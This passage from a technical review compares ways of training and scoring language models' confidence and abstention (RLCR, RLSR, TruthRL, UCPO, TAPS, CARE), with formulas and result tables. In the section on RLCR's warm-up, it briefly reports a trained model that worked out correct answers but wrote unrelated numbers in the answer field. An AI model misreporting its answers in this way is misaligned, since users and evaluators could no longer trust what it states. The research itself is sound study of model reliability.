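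RLCR ranked answers better on average across the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for the best alternatives. The answer probability did better than RLCR on both math datasets (0.79 against 0.72 and 0.78 against 0.74), but it ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 on the remaining four, where RLCR ranged from 0.55 to 0.73.

The RLCR-trained model's calibration also varied across datasets. It got 91% of common-sense questions right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, so its confidence was mostly too low. On SimpleQA it got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34, so its confidence was mostly too high. A confidence threshold chosen on HotpotQA would be too strict for the common-sense questions and too lenient for SimpleQA.

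After math training, both classifiers beat plain RLCR at ranking math answers. RLCR matched them only with a warm-up, in which the model learned from 500 examples that included DeepSeek-R1's analyses of uncertainty. The warm-up also gave the best ranking on other subjects, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A short warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered the ranking score (AUROC) from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the better ranking may therefore have come from recognizing these misreported answers.

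The reward accounts for most of RLCR's improvement in calibration. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompting the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below RLVR's, and cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to RLVR's 92.

The gains in ranking were smaller for other models. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B. Those comparisons used only the RLVR models' stated confidence as a baseline, not classifiers or answer probabilities.

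### Rewarding the order of answers

RLSR, from Luo and colleagues, rewards ranking instead of calibration. It sorts a batch of N answers from least to most confident and gives the answer in position r a weight of

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N-1}+\dots+\frac1{N-r+1}$$

RLSR adds an answer's weight to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so RLSR penalizes an error in the most confident answer about eight times as heavily as one in the least confident. AURC weights errors the same way but gives no credit for right answers. RLSR adds that credit so that the model also learns from them. In the main experiments, each batch had 32 answers to each of 48 questions, or 1,536 in total.

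The average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is 2p − 1 times its weight. Moving up therefore raises the average reward for any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. The incentive is four times as strong at 90% as at 60%, which tends to put the 90% answer first, but the reward doesn't train the model to state confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. This fits the first section's finding that RLSR had worse calibration than RLCR despite better ranking.

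Luo and colleagues also tried other confidence scores. They retrained RLCR and RLSR with each score in the reward, but used the same RLVR model throughout. The table shows AURC (lower is better) for Qwen2.5-7B after HotpotQA training, first on two versions of HotpotQA and then on six other datasets.

| Score | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
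| Token probability | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.37 |

RLSR did best with stated confidence, but scoring the RLVR model's answers by agreement worked better still, without any confidence training. Using RLSR to train for agreement improved AURC only from 0.37 to 0.35. RLSR would therefore add little here for a developer who can generate eight answers per question, but more for one who can generate only one.

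RLSR's advantage with stated confidence also depends on the test and training settings. When the researchers repeated the test five times with some randomness in the answers, its lead over RLCR on HotpotQA shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. With 32 questions per training batch instead of 48, RLSR's AURC on other datasets rose from 0.41 to 0.47, no better than RLVR. After math training, its AURC on math was only slightly lower than the others, at 0.24 against 0.26 for RLCR and 0.28 for RLVR.

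On questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, RLVR's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. RLSR's averaged 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong, a gap of 0.37, while RLCR's averaged 0.45 and 0.39, a gap of 0.06. These gaps partly reflect how much of the confidence scale each model uses. Rescaling could widen RLCR's gap without changing the order of its answers, so AURC is better evidence of how well each model's confidence can filter out wrong answers.

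Reported results for RLCR also conflict. In Luo and colleagues' version, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy was 48% in the most confident tenth of answers and 47% in the most confident half. Damani and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.80 for RLCR on the same kind of questions. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that implies about 88% accuracy in the top tenth and an AURC of roughly 0.33. The corresponding figures for RLSR were 76% and 0.44.

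One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues trained only a very small set of added weights. Whatever the cause, their comparison doesn't show that rewarding order works better than rewarding calibration. The classifiers that Damani and colleagues added to RLVR also had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 on these questions, so neither kind of confidence training clearly outperforms them there.

### The medical exam test

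Luo and colleagues then applied the HotpotQA-trained models to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models got 57% to 59% right when they answered every question, and the researchers wanted 75% of the answers given to be right. They chose thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another.

| Model | Coverage, first set | Accuracy, first set | Coverage, test set | Accuracy, test set |
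|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 1.7% | 81.0% | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| RLSR | 3.0% | 78.9% | 3.0% | 78.9% |

No threshold on the RLVR model's stated confidence gave 75% accuracy. Even among answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, only 66.6% were right. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of about 48, compressed the stated values to between 0.50 and 0.62 but kept their order, so it didn't help.

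RLSR met the target, but at 3% coverage it answered only about 38 test questions, 30 of them correctly. With so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. RLCR got 13 of about 18 questions right, and one more right answer would have put it above the target too.

Coverage is the larger problem. A model with 58% accuracy and a perfect confidence score could answer about 77% of the questions while meeting the 75% target. Luo and colleagues also used only stated confidence in this test, although agreement between samples had worked much better for RLVR on the other datasets. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needed retraining.

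### Fine-tuning a scorer on graded answers

Lighter training can produce a confidence score without changing the answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. They collected answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models, graded them, and trained the added weights to predict whether an answer was right. A system can switch these weights off to answer a question and on to score the answer. The method is in effect a scorer added afterwards that reuses most of the answering model.

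The researchers trained on about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU exam questions, with and without answer options. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat prompting and sampling, and the benefit of more examples shrank after about 5,000. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.11 but barely changed AUROC (0.70 to 0.72).

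A small network using the unchanged model's last layer beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions. It did worse when the model wrote its own answer, and a network trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly to written answers. The LoRA scorer transferred well and even outperformed a network trained on written answers.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the scorers on 62 programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 for Llama 2, from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral and from 0.47 to 0.70 for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. These figures are uncertain, especially for Llama 2, which solved only two of the problems. Calibration improved for Mistral but got slightly worse for the other two models.

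The scorers don't seem to depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. A scorer built on Mistral predicted Llama 2's errors better than one built on Llama 2. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original grades, so the scorer could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. That scorer still did about as well as the network on the unchanged model, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers.

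The later classifiers in Damani and colleagues' experiments used the same basic approach with a full second model, yet their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60 outside the training domain. This may be because each classifier learned from one domain, while Kapoor and colleagues used 16 datasets. A fair test of RLCR would compare it with a scorer trained on similarly varied data.

### Confidence and commitment

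Without confidence training, a model's stated confidence may track whether it will stand by an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight off-the-shelf models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

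Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness, averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Token probabilities predicted the two almost equally well. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities also identified right answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

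Part of the gap could arise automatically, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70, that confidence predicts its choices perfectly, however poorly it tracks the truth. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit, but random noise would produce the same pattern if it affected both the stated number and the later choice. Under either explanation, the remainder does not help filter out wrong answers.

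Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence, but not to token probabilities, changed how often the model abstained.

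Given these results, an ordinary model's stated confidence is a weak baseline for judging confidence training. Token probabilities are a better baseline for models that answer directly. The choice is less clear for reasoning models, whose stated confidence identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran suggests that training should tie the internal state behind a model's stated confidence to correctness, not just the stated confidence. RLCR and RLSR reward only what the model writes, and neither Damani and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested whether this training also changes the internal state.

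## Which works better when both answer the same share of questions?

In the most direct comparison so far, a threshold on an unchanged model beat two of three abstention training methods but lost to the third, TruthRL. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a threshold did about as well as TruthRL, or slightly better. Retraining therefore seems to help mainly by improving the answers, not by teaching the model when to refuse.

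### Why single scores mislead

Studies of abstention training often report one score over all questions, which requires assigning a value to abstentions. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly counts it the same as a right one. TruthRL's main measure, right answers minus wrong answers, values an abstention halfway between the two.

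The number of wrong answers and the score of right minus wrong answers can both improve even if the model abstains at random. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, then declines half of the questions at random. On average it now gets 20 right and 30 wrong. The number of wrong answers has halved and the score has risen from −20 to −10, but 60% of the given answers are still wrong. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, avoids this problem but doesn't measure how many questions the model declined.

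Matched coverage deals with both problems. If a trained model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions, the comparison uses the 700 most confident answers from the other system.

### Splitting the risk in two

At a fixed coverage, an abstention method can reduce errors by changing the answers or by withholding wrong ones:

$$\text{errors after}=\text{errors before}-(\text{corrected}-\text{spoiled})-\text{wrong answers withheld}$$

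"Corrected" and "spoiled" count only questions that the system still answers. With N questions and coverage c, the system gives cN answers. Dividing by that number gives the selective risk:

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention, and G_ans is the net number of corrected answers per answer given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

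Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The system gives 70 of the model's answers and withholds the other 30, 24 of which are wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. In the formula, r₀/c is 57.1% and the last term is 0.3/0.7 × 80% = 34.3%. If training also corrects a net five of the 70 given answers, 11 errors remain and the risk falls to 15.7%.

A threshold on an unchanged model has a G_ans of zero. Withholding answers at random gives an average G_dis of r₀, so a G_dis of 80% is good in this example but no better than chance for a model that gets 80% of questions wrong. Each withheld question is also scored by the original model's answer, so declining it counts as a good refusal even if training would have corrected that answer.

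### The three abstention methods

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Each training set had 5,000 or 10,000 questions, and the models had no documents to consult. They compared R-Tuning, TruthRL and a newer method, UCPO, against thresholds applied to the original models.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, address a problem with giving abstention a fixed reward in GRPO. An abstention can get a negative advantage just because most other samples are right, even if the rest are wrong. UCPO therefore compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and gives an abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

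$$\gamma=\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u)-\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions among the samples. With three right answers, three wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.33, so abstaining becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and five abstentions, it is −0.35, so abstaining becomes less likely.

UCPO skips any group of sampled answers that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong one. If the model has a 5% chance of getting a question right, five samples contain no right answer 77% of the time. So the model learns little from the questions it most needs to decline.

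Zeng and colleagues did not compare UCPO with a confidence threshold. On one set of exam questions, 81.1% of the answers from their UCPO version of Llama were right, compared with 71.2% for a version trained only for accuracy. Their scores imply that the UCPO version answered about 74% of the questions. A confidence threshold that limited the accuracy-only version to the same share of questions could match the UCPO version's accuracy if 57% of the answers it withheld were wrong. If answers were withheld at random, about 29% of them would be wrong.

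### Results at matched coverage

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. In each row, every system answers the same share of questions as the abstention method named in that row. That share differs between rows, so risks can be compared only within a row. TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select", trains the model only to answer correctly and then adds a threshold.

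| Method that sets the coverage | Mean coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Semantic entropy, which leaves the weights unchanged, beat R-Tuning by 5.4 percentage points and UCPO by 7.3. UCPO did worst on PopQA, where 61% of its answers were wrong for Qwen2.5 and 72% for Qwen3, partly because it answered too many questions. The published figures imply that the original Qwen2.5 got about 20% of PopQA right, so even a perfect filter that answered 37% of the questions, as UCPO did, would have gotten about 47% of its answers wrong, compared with 53% for semantic entropy.

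Overall, the original models with semantic entropy had a risk 4.4 points higher than TruthRL. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5, for example, the risk was 22.1% with semantic entropy and 16.2% with TruthRL. The two methods were about equally good at declining questions the original model got wrong, which made up 86% of the questions TruthRL declined and 87% of those semantic entropy declined. TruthRL had a lower risk because it had corrected a net 6.1 of every 100 answers it gave.

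The same was true on average. The original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those semantic entropy withheld. P(True) and token probability did worse, at 74.8% and 59.5%. In the formula, TruthRL's better answers reduced the risk by about 5 points, while semantic entropy's slightly better selection reduced it by 0.7 points. A developer who compared TruthRL only with token probability would wrongly conclude that TruthRL was much better at choosing when to abstain.

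### Training for accuracy and then adding a threshold

TAPS uses GRPO to train on the same questions as the abstention methods, rewarding a right answer with +1 and anything else with −1. This training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. At the same coverage and with the same kind of confidence score, it also lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points.

The results against TruthRL varied by model. This table gives the average risk over the three datasets at the same coverage as the default TruthRL version.

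| Model | TruthRL | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 29.4% | 26.8% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 30.6% | 27.3% | 25.6% |

TAPS with a probe was clearly better than TruthRL on Qwen3, about equal on Qwen2.5 and worse on Llama. Across three TruthRL versions with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

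TAPS also changes the model's weights, so its results are evidence against training a model to refuse, but not against retraining in general. When they answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, the original models did worse than both TruthRL and TAPS.

The experiment covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, which helps both the retrained models and the probe. The probe needs labeled answers, but the answer key already required for accuracy training can supply those labels. The figures appear to come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

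The grading probably didn't favor any method much. A separate language model graded the test answers. It agreed with people on 91% of 300 outputs, and its errors were mostly rejections of right answers. The researchers also left out any question where a system produced an unusable output. Most of these failures came from the original models, so they might do somewhat worse in practice than the tables show.

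### When accuracy training weakens the confidence score

Accuracy training sometimes made wrong answers harder to spot. For Llama, it often lowered the AUROC of the scores that need no labels, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When Llama answered 74% of TriviaQA questions, the same share as R-Tuning, accuracy training raised its risk from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.0% with a probe.

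Accuracy training did the most damage among the most confident answers. On Natural Questions, UCPO's coverage for Qwen2.5 was only 15%, or about 500 answers. With semantic entropy at that coverage, 19.8% of the original model's answers were wrong, compared with 36.9% after accuracy training. Ties are a likely reason, since accuracy training tends to make models repeat themselves and semantic entropy can't rank answers on which all ten samples agree. A large tied group would also explain why the trained model's error rate rose only from 36.9% at 15% coverage to 43.3% at 51%.

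A probe gives finer scores, but TAPS with a probe still had a risk of 23.8% on the same 15% of questions, worse than the original model with semantic entropy. The same happened with Qwen3 on Natural Questions at 17% coverage, by a smaller margin (19.2% against 17.6%). A developer who wants only a few very reliable answers may therefore do better without accuracy training.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe after accuracy training and suggest that this is why the probe's performance held up. They don't report how the old probe would have done on the trained model, so the benefit of refitting is unknown. Across all four scores, accuracy training improved AURC in 28 of 36 cases, often despite a lower AUROC, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse ranking.

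### Who controls the coverage?

A developer using TAPS can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Retraining with TruthRL using a different reward for abstaining barely changed mean coverage, which was 55%, 56% and 55% at rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. For Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% at the lowest reward to 46% at the highest, although a higher reward for abstaining should lower it.

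In a wider test with Qwen2.5, the model answered nearly everything when an abstention earned −1, the same as an error. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further changed it little. GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this because, as with the error penalty earlier, it cancels out the size of the abstention reward unless a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Each group here had just five samples. In the original TruthRL tests with web pages, however, changing the reward moved coverage from 85% to 66%.

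A developer can also add a threshold to TruthRL. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers from TruthRL's version of Qwen3, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA. TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage, and the two methods were about equal on TriviaQA. The added threshold can only lower TruthRL's coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

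Training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt would avoid this problem. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on the open model OLMo 3 7B, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but more than 93% when also asked for a short reply. An external threshold on rescaled P(True) scored better at every threshold from 30% to 75%. The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, however, generalized to the 75% threshold well enough to score better than always abstaining.

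Moon also compared P(True) with a prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain". At the same coverage (7% to 9%), P(True) was 2 to 4 points more accurate on average, which was within the margin of error. So the prompt may have selected answers about as well, but it gave no control over how many questions the model answered.

Some evidence also favors abstention training. Moon, Mohamadi and colleagues found in 2025 that models each trained for a single error penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Such training could suit a developer whose penalty is high and won't change.

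### Does confidence training change the picture?

In some studies, a model trained to state its confidence beat an accuracy-trained model with an added score, but those results depend heavily on the choice of score. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better than added classifiers did, but they tested no score based on repeated sampling. Luo and colleagues tested one, with every model answering 25% of HotpotQA questions. Of the answers selected by RLSR's stated confidence, 36.8% were wrong, compared with 26.6% for the accuracy-trained model using agreement among eight answers. On unfamiliar datasets, the error rates were 39.3% and 31.6%.

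A newer method provides a stronger case for training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) introduced CARE, which rewards confidence according to how a filter would use it. During training, CARE pools 384 answers and, for each of several error limits, finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers while staying within the limit. It then rewards right answers for scoring above each threshold and wrong answers for scoring below it. If a strict limit puts the threshold at 0.9 and a lenient one puts it at 0.6, a wrong answer at 0.8 earns a reward under the strict limit and a penalty under the lenient one.

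CARE also rewards the model for using varied confidence values. Models trained with RLCR tend to output round numbers such as 0.9, and the resulting ties can make a 5% error limit impossible to meet.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and compared CARE with a setup in which a second 7-billion-parameter model scored the answers of a model trained for accuracy. Each cell shows the largest coverage (share of questions answered) with at most 5% of answers wrong, then the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

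| Training and test questions | Accuracy training plus classifier | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, tested on math | 33.6% / 0.128 | 0.8% / 0.193 | 42.4% / 0.125 |
| Math, tested on other subjects | 1.5% / 0.452 | 4.9% / 0.387 | 15.9% / 0.377 |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 14.2% / 0.065 | 34.7% / 0.061 | 74.7% / 0.044 |
| HotpotQA, tested on other datasets | 6.0% / 0.420 | 12.3% / 0.366 | 23.6% / 0.332 |

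On familiar math questions, the classifier's AURC was almost as good as CARE's, but it fell further behind on new subjects. After HotpotQA training, CARE was also 4 points more accurate on the other datasets, so part of its lead came from better answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose the thresholds using the test answers, so the coverages are best cases. They didn't test agreement or semantic entropy, so it isn't clear whether CARE would beat the strongest added scores.

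Training can also improve an added score directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) rewards right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. If seven of eight samples repeat one wrong answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, the eighth gets the higher reward. This discourages the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, although the model still learns nothing from eight identical wrong answers.

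The researchers trained models on HotpotQA, then ranked their answers by semantic entropy on that dataset and three others not used in training. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the new reward improved average AURC from 0.378 to 0.364 for Llama, from 0.493 to 0.445 for Qwen and from 0.401 to 0.361 for Mistral. Average accuracy stayed within 2 points of that from accuracy-only training.

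Semantic entropy on the original models also beat RLCR's stated confidence in this test, but the comparison was uneven. Yu and colleagues scored RLCR on a single answer. For the other models, they took 16 samples and counted a question as right if at least half of the samples were right. Under that rule, a question with widely scattered answers could almost never count as right, which favors any score based on agreement, including semantic entropy.
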